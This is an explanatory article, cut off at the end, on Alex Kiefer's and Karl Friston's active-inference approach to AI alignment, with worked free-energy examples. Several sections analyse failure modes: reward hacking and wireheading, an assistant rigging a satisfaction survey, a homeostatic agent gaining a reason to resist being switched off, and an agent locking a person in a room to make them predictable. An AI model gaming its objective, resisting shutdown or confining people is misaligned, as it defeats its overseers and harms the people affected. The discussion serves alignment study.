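# Alex B. Kiefer on aligning free-energy-based agents with human values

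## Alex Kiefer and the basics of active inference

Alex B. Kiefer is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who works on active inference, a mathematical theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. His writing on artificial intelligence focuses on what an artificial agent would need in order to share human values. A common approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, is to shape their behaviour. For instance, developers train a language model on human ratings of its answers so that it gives better ones. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) grants that such training constrains what models do, but doubts that it is enough to give them anything like human motivation.

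Kiefer uses "deep alignment" to mean alignment in the structure of motivation, which requires that the other system "values anything at all". A system could pass every behavioural test and still not meet this requirement, and Kiefer thinks agents simulated on digital computers do not meet it. In an earlier white paper, he and nineteen co-authors were more hopeful, suggesting that people and machines might come to share goals by sharing models of the world. Both positions rest on the same mathematics and are hard to understand without it.

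### Kiefer's papers

An early, undated profile, *Alexander B. Kiefer*, lists Kiefer as a doctoral candidate in philosophy and cognitive science at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. His interests then included neural networks that learn without labelled examples, and statistical accounts of how minds represent things. Five later works lead up to his position on alignment.

- In 2020 he published "Psychophysical Identity and Free Energy".
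- In 2022 he published "Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology" with Ryan Smith and Maxwell Ramstead.
- The white paper also appeared in 2022, with a journal version in 2024. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, propose networks of people and machines that pass their beliefs to one another. Kiefer is the third of its twenty authors.
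- In March 2025 the journal *Entropy* published his paper on motivation that comes from within an agent. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats active inference and two neighbouring theories as variations on one idea, that agents keep their possibilities as open as certain constraints allow.
- In August 2025 he released *On the possibility of deep alignment*, which carries that idea over to AI and to the hardware it runs on.

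The white paper lists Kiefer's affiliations as VERSES, a company, and the philosophy department of Monash University in Melbourne. His 2025 papers list VERSES and the Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies, and the August paper also lists a separate body, the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. The journal version of *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) includes a declaration that VERSES employed him and funded the research but had no part in the analysis or the decision to publish. The August paper is hardly advocacy for his employer, though, since VERSES sold agent software and Kiefer argues there that simulated agents lack real motivation even when free energy minimisation governs them.

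### VERSES and Karl Friston

VERSES AI is a publicly traded company that issues its announcements from Vancouver and had its research lab in Los Angeles. Its main product, Genius, is software that makes predictions and decisions for businesses under uncertainty. The company based its research on the ideas of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the first author of the white paper. *VERSES Monthly Newsletter June 2025* (2025) gives his title as Chief Scientist and credits him as the architect of AXIOM, a "digital brain" design the company introduced that month. In an interview the company published in August 2025, Friston called the collaboration a convergence of academia and industry, and traced his involvement to the company's early plans for a "spatial web".

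The arrangement ended in 2026. In February, VERSES AI (2026) announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, who both co-wrote the white paper, had resigned for personal reasons. On June 18, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and that it had accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer. The interim chief executive, David Scott, described four months of failed attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets. The company blamed limited capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to reach revenue. These reasons are little evidence about whether the theory is sound, but the white paper, a programme for "the next decade (and beyond)", has lost the company that sponsored it. Kiefer's listed affiliation with VERSES dates from before the closure.

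### Generative models and surprise

According to Friston's free energy principle, one can describe anything that persists as keeping its observations unsurprising under a model of its world. Friston and colleagues begin their argument with boundaries. A thing is distinct from its surroundings because some parts of the universe don't directly influence others. For instance, air temperature affects a person's internal organs only through the skin. In a changing world, such a boundary lasts only to the extent that the thing can predict and control what happens at the boundary. To do that, it needs, at least implicitly, a statistical model of how outside events cause what it senses.

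The generative model, in its simplest form, is a joint probability distribution P(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. It can be split into a prior, P(s), which gives the probability of each state before any evidence, and a likelihood, P(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation given the state. For an agent that acts, the model also covers how states change over time and how the agent's actions change them. In this literature, an agent's "beliefs" are probability distributions, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to be aware of them.

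"Surprise" is also a technical term, meaning the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln P(o). It is zero for an observation with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. Low surprise is the same as high model evidence, so the white paper describes persisting as gathering evidence for one's own model, or "self-evidencing".

Friston and colleagues apply this account to everything "from rocks to rockstars". That breadth is a problem for anyone asking Kiefer's question, because if a rock fits the description, fitting it does not distinguish things that have values from things that don't. Active inference is narrower. It is a theory and design method for agents that perceive, learn and act by maximising the evidence for their generative models.

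### Variational free energy

An agent can seldom compute surprise directly. To find P(o) it would have to add up the probability of the observation under every hidden state that might have produced it, and in a rich model there are far too many. The way around this is to hold an approximate belief about the hidden states, Q(s), and to minimise a quantity that is computable, the variational free energy:

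F = E( ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) )

Here E stands for the average over hidden states, weighted by Q. The joint probability P(o, s) equals P(s|o) times P(o), and substituting that product gives

F = −ln P(o) + D( Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) )

The D term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when they match and never negative. Free energy therefore cannot fall below surprise, and it equals surprise exactly when the agent's belief is the one Bayes' rule would give. Splitting the joint probability the other way, into P(o|s) times P(s), produces the form that the white paper uses:

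F = D( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E( ln P(o|s) ) = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the revised belief explains what the agent observed. An agent that minimises F explains its data while changing its beliefs no more than necessary, and Friston and colleagues see this as a version of Occam's razor.

A small example shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. An agent assigns rain a prior probability of 0.2, then sees wet pavement. Under its model, the pavement is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it has not, so the overall probability of the observation is 0.26 and the surprise is about 1.35. If the agent keeps its prior belief, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and F is 1.86. If it becomes certain that it has rained, accuracy is excellent but complexity rises to 1.61, and F is 1.71. F is lowest when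 the agent assigns rain a probability of about 0.69, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and its value there is 1.35, equal to the surprise.

Signs are a source of confusion in this literature. The white paper introduces free energy as a lower bound on model evidence and, equivalently, an upper bound on surprise. Strictly, the *negative* of free energy is the lower bound on (log) evidence, as the published *Entropy* paper states. The agent minimizes free energy itself, which is the upper bound on surprise.

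Perception, learning and action all serve this objective. In perception, the agent adjusts its beliefs about current states to fit the data, as with the wet pavement. In learning, it adjusts the parameters of its model, such as how reliably rain wets the pavement. In action, it changes the data by bringing about observations that are already likely under its model. The three run in a loop, since every action produces new observations for the agent to explain.

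One more way of writing F matters for Kiefer in particular:

F = E( −ln P(o, s) ) − H( Q(s) ) = energy − entropy

The energy term is low when the belief concentrates on states that fit the model and the data. Entropy, H, measures how spread out the belief is. F subtracts it, so minimising F pushes entropy up, and the agent holds the least committed belief that the evidence permits. Kiefer considers this maximisation of entropy under constraints to be the core of inference and also of motivation in living things.

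### Expected free energy

To plan, an agent has to score observations it has not yet made. Active inference scores each policy, meaning a sequence of actions, by the free energy the agent expects if it follows that policy. Starting from its present belief, it runs its model forward to predict the states the policy would lead to, Q(s|π), and from those the observations it would receive, Q(o|π). The score for one time step is

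G = E( ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o, s|π) )

where the average now runs over predicted observations as well as predicted states. The scores for all the time steps add up to the policy's total, and lower is better.

One standard form of G comes from splitting the joint probability into P(s|o, π) times P(o), and putting the agent's own updated belief, Q(s|o, π), in place of the exact one:

G ≈ E( ln Q(s|π) − ln Q(s|o, π) − ln P(o) )

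The first two terms compare the belief before an observation with the belief after it. On average their difference is minus the divergence of the later belief from the earlier, and that divergence is the information gain, which is never negative. Hence

G = −E( ln P(o) ) − information gain

P(o) now encodes the outcomes the agent prefers, so a goal is represented as a belief about what the agent will observe, where reinforcement learning would use a reward. The expected value of ln P(o) is high when a policy leads to preferred outcomes. Good policies must have low G, so this term needs exactly one minus sign. A second minus inside the brackets would make the agent seek the outcomes it least prefers. Information gain also takes a minus sign, so policies that teach the agent something score better.

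The other standard form is

G = D( Q(o|π) ‖ P(o) ) + E( H( P(o|s) ) ) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects to visit. Friston and colleagues identify risk with expected complexity and ambiguity with expected inaccuracy, so planning extends the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy into the future.

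The two forms are equal as long as the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the information-gain form gives −E( ln P(o) ) minus the entropy of the predicted observations, plus the ambiguity. The first two terms together are the risk.

The white paper's example of low ambiguity is switching on the lights in a dark room. Say an agent is looking for keys that are equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer, and has no preference between them. With the lamp on, it will see where the keys are. In the dark, a glance is no better than a coin toss. Risk is zero either way. Ambiguity is zero with the lamp on and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in the dark, so G is 0 with the lamp on and 0.69 in the dark. The information-gain form gives the same totals, since the preference term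 is 0.69 for both policies and only switching on the lamp yields an information gain, also of 0.69.

If the agent now dislikes bright light, this adds risk to the lamp policy, but the agent still turns on the lamp unless it prefers darkness by more than two to one. This threshold can be calculated exactly because G measures curiosity and preference in the same units. Kiefer points out that without preferences, minimising G amounts to seeking information and nothing else. Only the preferences matter once there is nothing left to learn.

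The agent uses the softmax function to turn the policies' scores into probabilities, then samples its next action from them. Each policy's probability is proportional to the exponential of −G, so lower-scoring policies are more likely to be chosen but not guaranteed. If it had no preference about brightness, the agent in the example would choose the lamp with probability two thirds. Working models usually add a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and a term for habit.

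Neither formula specifies which outcomes P(o) should favour. The drive to reduce uncertainty follows from the mathematics, whatever the agent's model contains, but the goals must come from another source, which in most simulations is the programmer.

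## Preferences as prior beliefs, compared with rewards

A programmer gives an active inference agent a goal by writing a prior preference, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. For instance, an agent that runs a heater might assign a high probability to sensing a temperature near 20 degrees and a very low probability to sensing 5 degrees. If it senses 5 degrees, its surprise is high. The agent can't revise this belief to lower its surprise, because the programmer has fixed it, so it turns on the heater.

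A reward is easy to convert into a prior of this kind. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* does so with the softmax function, applied to the reward r of each final state. In its usual form, this makes each probability proportional to exp(βr), where β is a parameter. Taking logarithms gives

ln P(o) = βr(o) − constant

An agent that maximised only the expected value of ln P(o) would therefore be an ordinary reward maximiser. β sets the precision of the preference. If a good outcome earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0, β = 2.2 gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, and β = 6.9 gives it 0.999. An active inference agent differs from a reward maximiser because expected free energy also includes information gain.

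### The white paper's case against reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning methods maximise the sum of rewards an agent expects from its actions. Friston and colleagues object that the reward is arbitrary. They think an agent should seek observations typical of the kind of thing it is, and they have it rate every outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Its preferences can be precise, such as not being eaten or embarrassed, or loose, such as "I prefer coffee in the morning, but tea is nice". Such an agent tries to satisfy many constraints well enough, whereas a reward maximiser tries to make a single total as large as possible.

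They also consider curiosity to be as fundamental to intelligence as reward, and active inference has it built in. They treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as what active inference becomes when the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference among the others.

All twenty authors, Kiefer included, take this position jointly, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. If an agent's preferences about coffee and embarrassment are independent, ln P(o) is a sum with one term for each, so the agent still trades them off within a single total. A reinforcement learning engineer could write down the same weighted sum. Curiosity isn't unique to active inference either, and Kiefer cites machine learning work on artificial curiosity that goes back to 1991. And if a reward maximiser is just an active inference agent with one sharp preference, choosing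 active inference doesn't by itself rule out anything a reward maximiser might do.

Beren Millidge, a co-author of the white paper, had already examined the overlap with three colleagues in *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020). Control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning, also treats choosing an action as inference. The programmer leaves the agent's model of the world neutral and adds a separate variable for "acting optimally", which is more probable when reward is high. The agent then infers which actions it would take if it were acting optimally. Active inference instead makes the preferences part of the model itself. Millidge and his colleagues found that the two approaches differ mainly in how they build value into the model.

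Jeff Beck defends the free energy principle in *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, a page of posts from the forum LessWrong. He agrees, though, that in theory one can map either kind of agent onto the other with a suitable reward function and inference algorithm.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's prior preference gives "user satisfied" a probability of 0.9 and "user not satisfied" a probability of 0.1. Its observations reveal the user's state, so ambiguity is zero and each plan's score is its risk, the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes. Plan A satisfies the user with probability 0.8, and plan B with probability 1.

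Risk of A = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Risk of B = ln(1/0.9) = 0.105

Lower is better, so the agent favours plan A. A reward maximiser would pick plan B under any reward that is higher for a satisfied user than for a dissatisfied one.

The agent favours the worse plan because its preference is a target frequency. A plan that satisfied the user exactly nine times in ten would have zero risk, and plan B satisfies the user more often than that. The choice can also be explained by curiosity. On the preference term alone, where lower is better, B scores 0.105 and A scores 0.545. But under plan A the agent doesn't know beforehand whether the user will be satisfied, so it learns something by looking. That information gain is worth 0.500, which is enough to make the agent choose A.

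If the programmer raises the preference to 0.999, the risks become 0.882 for A and 0.001 for B, so the agent favors B. The agent switches from A to B when it prefers satisfaction by about twelve to one, a probability of roughly 0.924. Even at 0.999, an agent that samples its plans through a plain softmax would still choose A about 29% of the time, unless the programmer also used the temperature setting to make the lower-risk plan more likely.

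Specifying values therefore takes more than ranking outcomes correctly. A designer might write 0.9 to mean "strongly prefers satisfied users" and get an agent that aims to leave one user in ten dissatisfied. If the designer gave "nobody gets hurt" a probability of 0.999, the agent would slightly prefer a plan that hurts someone once in a thousand times to one that never does. Sometimes the designer does want the agent to match a distribution, and *A formal model of interpersonal inference* mentions conserving resources and sharing goods among members of a group. For most human values, though, people want more or less of something and have no particular frequency in mind. A very high precision makes the agent pursue that, but it also brings the agent close to the reward maximiser that the white paper set out to replace.

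### Whether such priors are beliefs or desires

Calling a goal a belief also invites a common-sense objection. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) points out that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* describes the difference as one of "direction of fit": a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas an agent with an unmet desire tries to change the world. Critics doubt that a prediction can motivate an agent enough to play the role of a desire.

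Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that whether active inference includes desires depends on the model. Models of motor control need not include them. Models of decision-making do, because their mathematics encodes what an agent desires and how strongly, although no term in the equations is called "desire". Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and they argue that the theory can sharpen everyday psychology by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward. Kiefer's later solo work distinguishes desires by how they respond to prediction error, describing them as "driven, rather than eroded, by prediction error".

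In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) instead calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state to its confidence in particular courses of action.

Many simulations avoid Byrnes's objection by keeping two distributions, one for what the agent predicts and one for what it prefers. The assistant in the worked example predicts satisfaction with probability 0.8 under plan A while preferring 0.9, so what it wants can differ from what it expects. But the preference then closely resembles a reward, as Kiefer concedes in the *Entropy* paper. He counts the preference as a kind of intrinsic motivation, since it is built into the agent and not learned, but says that in computational models it "functions similarly to an ad hoc reward function". He adds that the theory doesn't require a separate preference distribution, because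 in one formulation a single model both predicts outcomes and defines which ones are preferred.

### Byrnes on designing AGI

Byrnes would describe the heater at the start of this section as a feedback controller, without mentioning prediction. He asks what would happen if its thermostat were sticky, or if the heater could switch on only once an hour. He argues that engineers can answer such questions easily when they think about control, but would struggle if they thought of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* counters with the DishBrain experiment, in which cultured neurons organised their activity towards a goal after receiving feedback on their actions. According to the reply, making sense of this without the free energy principle should be possible but is hard.

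Byrnes raises a more practical objection. He argues that learning to predict and learning to act need different algorithms, though one equation may cover both. Someone who expects a ball to bounce immediately sees what it does instead. When an action goes badly, the agent doesn't see which other action would have gone better, so it has to find out by trial and error. The white paper doesn't contradict Byrnes on this point, since Friston and colleagues say that active inference does not specify how a particular system should carry out the maximisation.

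Byrnes also worries about wishful thinking, which he thinks gets much worse when plans and desires are merged with beliefs. In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he says that a good design keeps them separate and updates them in different ways. He believes the human brain mostly does this, which is why he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash.

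Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, accepts that merging preferences with prior beliefs produces wishful thinking, but counts this in the theory's favour. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he said that people who hope to see a friend may be quicker to mistake a stranger for that friend. He thinks the same mechanism could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. Both men could be right, because wishful thinking may help explain human behaviour and still be a fault in a machine.

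### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or cost function in a way its designer did not intend. Kiefer's example is a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its sensors register no mess, so it can collect the reward by staying out of untidy rooms or switching off its camera. He distinguishes two cases in which the agent modifies itself. In wireheading it alters its sensors, and in reward tampering it alters the reward function, for instance to make it easier to maximise.

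The problem applies to language models too, since training rewards them for high scores, and an answer can score well without helping anyone. Kiefer notes that human feedback poses a special difficulty because nobody can write down the true reward function. Each human rating presumably reflects some idea of good behaviour, but that idea may differ from person to person.

Kiefer explains why a capable agent would hack its reward by comparing reward hacking with human addiction. Dopamine evolved to reinforce behaviour that helps people survive, but people can also trigger it directly with drugs or electrodes. This makes sense as a pursuit of short-term pleasure, but in humans it is also pathological. Kiefer writes that a pure reward maximiser has "no possible grounds for diverging from this course of action", because only its encoded reward counts in its decisions, not what the designer meant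 by it. Other things being equal, Kiefer expects the tendency to grow as the agent's model of itself and the world improves, because the agent will find more ways to raise its encoded reward.

This argument depends on the agent pursuing the reward signal. Training might instead give it a different goal that only correlated with reward during training. Such an agent might have no reason to tamper, though its goal could still be wrong.

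### Meeting a preference by changing the observations

Active inference agents are open to a similar failure. Kiefer imagines a powerful system that is trained to predict the next word or other input and learns to seize resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. He adds in a footnote that "in polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

To see the danger in the worked example, suppose the assistant learns from a survey whether the user is satisfied, and a third plan is to rig the survey so that it always reads "satisfied". The ambiguity term doesn't penalise this plan, because a rigged survey is perfectly predictable. The table gives the risk of each plan, assuming that the user is actually satisfied half the time when the survey is rigged.

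| Plan | Prefers to observe "satisfied", 0.9 | Prefers to observe "satisfied", 0.999 | Prefers the user to be satisfied, 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: satisfies the user 80% of the time | 0.044 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| B: always satisfies the user | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Rig the survey | 0.105 | 0.001 | 2.761 |

With the loose preference, the agent favours honest plan A over rigging the survey. The precise preference, which made it choose B over A, also makes rigging exactly as good as B, so the agent would rig the survey if plan B weren't available.

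One remedy, suggested by the last column, is to define the preference over the state of the world rather than over what the agent observes. The agent knows that rigging a survey doesn't make anyone happier, so that plan scores badly. This works only if the agent's model contains a state that corresponds to the user's satisfaction and the designer attaches the preference to that state alone. A reward defined over states has the same advantage and difficulty.

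Filan raised a version of this problem with Kulveit, asking why an agent that predicts it will see its hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of that. Kulveit replied that a still picture wouldn't fit the rest of the agent's model of the world, but he conceded that a good enough illusion can succeed. In the rubber hand experiments, an assistant touches a fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and participants start to treat the fake hand as their own. Kulveit said that if convincing illusions were easy to make, people might fall into wireheading traps more often. An advanced AI system may well be able to make such illusions easily, especially when its "senses" are files and sensor readings that it can edit.

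### Homeostatic goals

Kiefer considers whether a better objective would solve the problem, such as a homeostatic goal, which keeps some quantity near a set point, as the body does with its temperature. Active inference is well suited to such goals, which have a natural stopping point. Kiefer remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, the hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Because a system would drift far from its set points before it was destroyed, it could also come to "want" to avoid destruction. That would discourage the self-destructive hacking seen in addiction, but it could also give the system a reason to resist being switched off.

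Some active inference systems minimise free energy through many small local computations, with no single number that stands for the reward. Kiefer thinks this should make the objective at least marginally harder to hack.

Yet Kiefer calls the whole discussion a digression. He thinks the deeper problem is how a digital agent relates to the program that interprets its objective, and changing the objective doesn't address that problem.

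### Who chooses the prior

*The two conceptions of Active Inference* notes that active inference, in its most general form, leaves open where prior preferences come from. For living things, Kulveit credits evolution. He says that an active inference system without evolved preferences would explore a little and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. Evolution added priors for things like body temperature, which the brain cannot revise in response to evidence. Kulveit calls these "fixed priors", though he considers the term "super unfortunate". DNA can probably specify preferences about food, mating and perhaps social status, but it has no room to specify a career, so people learn the rest. Someone who has learned to expect to have a jacket in cold weather will pick one up on the way out, so the expectation works as a goal.

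AI developers have to do this job themselves. Kulveit suggests that they already do something similar when they fine-tune a language model, because fine-tuning sets its beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that these beliefs go very deep, since undoing the safety training of very large models cost less than a hundred dollars.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's beliefs and preferences separate and expressing both in natural language, so that people could read and oversee them. It also sets out experiments to test whether the design is safe. Byrnes recommends a similar separation, although he reaches that view by rejecting active inference.

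Beck would take the prior from human behaviour. He writes that a reward for ending world hunger might lead an AI to kill all humans, because the reward doesn't specify which means are acceptable. He would instead record people's actions and the outcomes in some area of decision-making, then train an agent to reproduce their joint distribution. The agent would behave like an average person. The developer could then make good outcomes slightly more frequent while holding the distribution of actions fixed, retrain the agent and repeat. Beck admits that some distributions of outcomes may be unachievable.

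Byrnes likes the aim but doubts that anyone could collect the data. Many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. Even when a movement is visible, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate or caused by a jostle or a gust of wind. And an AGI would be most useful for producing things like new inventions, which do not appear in any record of what people have done.

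## Shared models and belief sharing as a route to alignment

In their white paper, Friston, Kiefer and colleagues suggest that an AI could also get its goals from the people and machines it communicates with. They expect the most capable AI to emerge from a network of such agents, whose shared model of the world would give them shared goals.

### The elephant in the dark room

Friston and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being alone in a large, dark, locked room. The reader feels a tail, several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. In a second version, six people in different parts of the room tell each other what they feel, so they reach the same conclusion sooner.

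Suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.1 that there is an elephant, and each thing they touch is three times as likely if there is an elephant as if there isn't. One touch raises the probability only to 0.25, so if the six people kept quiet, none of them would believe there was an elephant. Six touches raise it to 0.99, whether one person makes all six or six people make one each and pool the evidence.

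The group is still not quite "one brain with twelve hands", because its members need common concepts, such as "trunk" and "leg", and a language for them. Each person must also separate what is specific to their own position from what is true for everyone. The agents share some factors of their generative models, where factors are the pieces that multiply together to make the full probability distribution. The six people share the factor for what is in the room, but not the factor for where each of them is standing.

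They also have to share only the evidence from their own touch, and each touch must be counted only once. If each person announced a final belief of 0.25 and the others multiplied the odds together, they would count their initial doubt six times and become almost certain that there was no elephant. If a report of one touch were repeated around the room and counted as six separate touches, everyone would be 99% sure that there was an elephant.

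### Messages and whom to listen to

Friston and colleagues describe the network as a factor graph, a diagram in which the nodes are factors and the lines between them carry messages. One can divide a very large graph into smaller ones and treat each as an agent. An agent reasons by passing messages within its own graph and shares beliefs by passing messages to other agents. Each message describes a probability distribution. In the simple models the white paper favours, this is a list of how probable each possibility is. The message therefore includes the sender's uncertainty, so the receiver can tell how much weight to give the belief.

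A message must also specify which shared factor it concerns and where it came from. As the first step towards the network, Friston and colleagues want a new modelling language and message protocol with spatial addresses, like the open standard that a working group at the engineering body IEEE was developing. They justify the addresses by analogy with the brain, but knowing a message's origin would also help an agent notice when a rumour had gone round in a circle. They doubt that unmodified English would be enough. When researchers trained AI agents to write prompts for language models, the agents often produced nonsense strings, which suggests to Friston and colleagues that the models don't understand English as people do.

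No agent can attend to every message, so each picks the ones from which it expects to gain the most information. Friston and colleagues consider the problem of choosing messages solved in principle. For example, if an agent considers two possibilities equally likely, it expects to gain 0.37 nats of information from a source it thinks is right 90% of the time and 0.02 nats from one it thinks is right 60% of the time, so it listens to the first.

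But the agent calculates these figures from its own model, so if it wrongly trusts a source, it will seek that source out and then overrate what it hears. A footnote in the white paper adds that agents that prefer certain kinds of partners can form "echo chambers". Friston and colleagues also argue that belief sharing limits both conformity and eccentricity, since radical beliefs may arise but "cannot by definition be the norm". That is true of any population, including one whose norm is wrong.

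### The roadmap and the record

The white paper ends with a roadmap of five stages. "Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions and doesn't imply consciousness.

| Stage | What defines it | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs to optimise a set value or cost function | Current AI | None given |
| S1: Sentient | Plans so as to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
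| S2: Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | Established | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Recognises the dispositions of users and other AIs and takes their perspective | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Emerges when sympathetic agents and their partners, including people, coordinate | Aspirational | 8 years |

Friston and colleagues equate S2 with what is popularly called artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly with superintelligence. They don't specify whether each timeframe refers to a demonstration or wide use. Counting from the first version of the white paper, in late 2022, S3 was due around the end of 2024 and S4 is due around the end of 2030. Both dates are about a year later if counted from the January 2024 revision.

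VERSES AI's research page repeats the four later stages and presents S2, S3 and S4 as work in progress. The company's best-known research result is AXIOM. According to Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, AXIOM masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play, with far less data and computation than deep reinforcement learning. That is impressive, but an agent can master an arcade game without understanding anyone else's point of view. When VERSES AI gave up its AI operations in June 2026, S3 was about eighteen months overdue by the earlier count.

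Other researchers have built sympathetic agents on a small scale. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) cite robots that take each other's expected free energy into account as they navigate. The researchers' own agents play a two-player game with four possible outcomes.

Systems that use large language models, which the roadmap would place at S0, have come closer to parts of S3 and S4. They work in teams, exchange messages in ordinary language and ask their users questions, which Friston and colleagues named as a step towards "genuine intelligence". These systems don't normally send each other explicit probability distributions, so their success is little evidence for belief sharing as the white paper defines it. It does suggest that ordinary language works better as a common medium than Friston and colleagues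 expected.

### The white paper on ethics

Friston and colleagues discuss alignment in a short section on ethics. They describe the usual problem as aligning human values with those of "hypothetical conscious AI agents" and place it under the broader heading of sympathetic intelligence. Sympathetic intelligence is the ability of agents to share parts of their models, take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate.

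They expect explicit models to be easier to inspect than today's "black boxes". An auditor could query the model and examine its inferences afterward, which may help to identify and measure bias. They also think shared models would give AI a theory of mind, an ability to represent what others think and want.

They argue that the network must protect people's individuality for architectural as well as moral reasons. Each person has had a different life and so knows something that no one else does, and collective intelligence needs that variety. They therefore reject the ant colony, whose members are mostly replaceable, as a model. In the dark room, six people holding the same leg would learn little more than one. But the architectural argument protects people only as sources of information. It is a reason to keep them different, but not to keep them free or well off, and it weakens as machines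 learn what people know.

Friston and colleagues admit that the network could settle into an equilibrium that lacks a healthy diversity of views, or one that resembles the equilibrium between predators and prey, and they don't explain how to avoid either. Adding layers that monitor the whole network raises questions of authority, and they want safeguards against "potential abuses of power". They also accept that biased data will produce biased AI whatever the technique. They write that narrowly technical means can't resolve such concerns, which will probably require some mix of new social policies, regulation and ethical norms.

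They are nonetheless "not pessimistic" and cite the human body as an example of nested intelligences working in harmony. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because a body keeps order partly by killing cells that misbehave.

### From shared models to shared goals

The white paper's hope for alignment depends on a short argument, which Friston and colleagues don't set out in steps but which one can reconstruct:

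1. Agents that share a generative model can predict each other.
2. An agent's goals are part of its generative model, as prior preferences.
3. So agents that share a generative model share goals.

Friston and colleagues write that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models". If two agents share every part of their models, the conclusion follows from the second step alone. But they claim only that interacting agents come to share a model or "at least some factors" of one. The people in the dark room can agree that there is an elephant while one wants to feed it and another wants its tusks. Pooling more evidence won't change what either of them wants, just as a cold reading doesn't change the temperature that a heater's programmer has chosen.

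Agents that interact for long enough may come to share preferences too. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which whole populations converge on one model, including its preferences, though "possibly at an evolutionary timescale". Even then, people might end up adopting the machines' preferences rather than the reverse.

Roman Leventov defended a stronger version of the argument in a forum post, *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023). Leventov divides a generative model into methodology, science and facts, and treats ethics as part of methodology. If people and AIs agreed on all three, they should arrive at the same plans, and goal alignment "will take care of itself". Without that agreement, asking an AI to make people happy would be risky, because the AI might have a different theory of what happiness is or whose happiness counts.

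A commenter, winstonne, replied with a zero-sum case in which someone clones an agent and puts both copies in a place with enough resources for only one. The copies have to compete even though they are identical. The answer in the thread accepted this as "a valid caveat" and conceded that the post should have taken more account of game theory.

Suppose each copy gives "I have food" a preference of 0.9. If the first copy gets the only ration, its surprise is 0.11 and the second copy's is 2.30. If the second copy gets it, the figures are reversed. The copies agree on every fact and can predict each other perfectly, but they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders because "I" refers to a different agent in each. Preferences in the white paper are about "me" in the same way.

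Leventov could answer that the copies would draw lots if their shared ethics were impartial. That may be right, but then their agreement on ethics, rather than on facts, prevents the conflict. Developers would still have to choose an ethics and get an AI to adopt it, which is much of the alignment problem.

### Making others predictable by controlling them

Friston and colleagues write that maximising model evidence means, heuristically, "making the world as predictable as possible". They expect agents to achieve this by "singing from the same hymn sheet". But an agent can also make others predictable by confining them, as a jailer does with a prisoner.

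Whether an active inference agent would choose to lock a person up depends on its preferences. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, and the agent can either leave them alone or lock them in the kitchen. The agent will see which room the person is in, so ambiguity is zero and the choice depends only on risk.

If the agent has no preference among the rooms, the risk is 0 for leaving the person alone and 2.08 for locking them in. The agent leaves the person free, because it learns something by looking. If it instead gives the kitchen a preference of 0.93 and each other room 0.01, the risk is 1.96 for leaving the person alone and 0.07 for locking them in, and the agent locks the door. The agent's curiosity gives people some protection, but a precise preference about what they do can override it.

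### Inferring what people prefer

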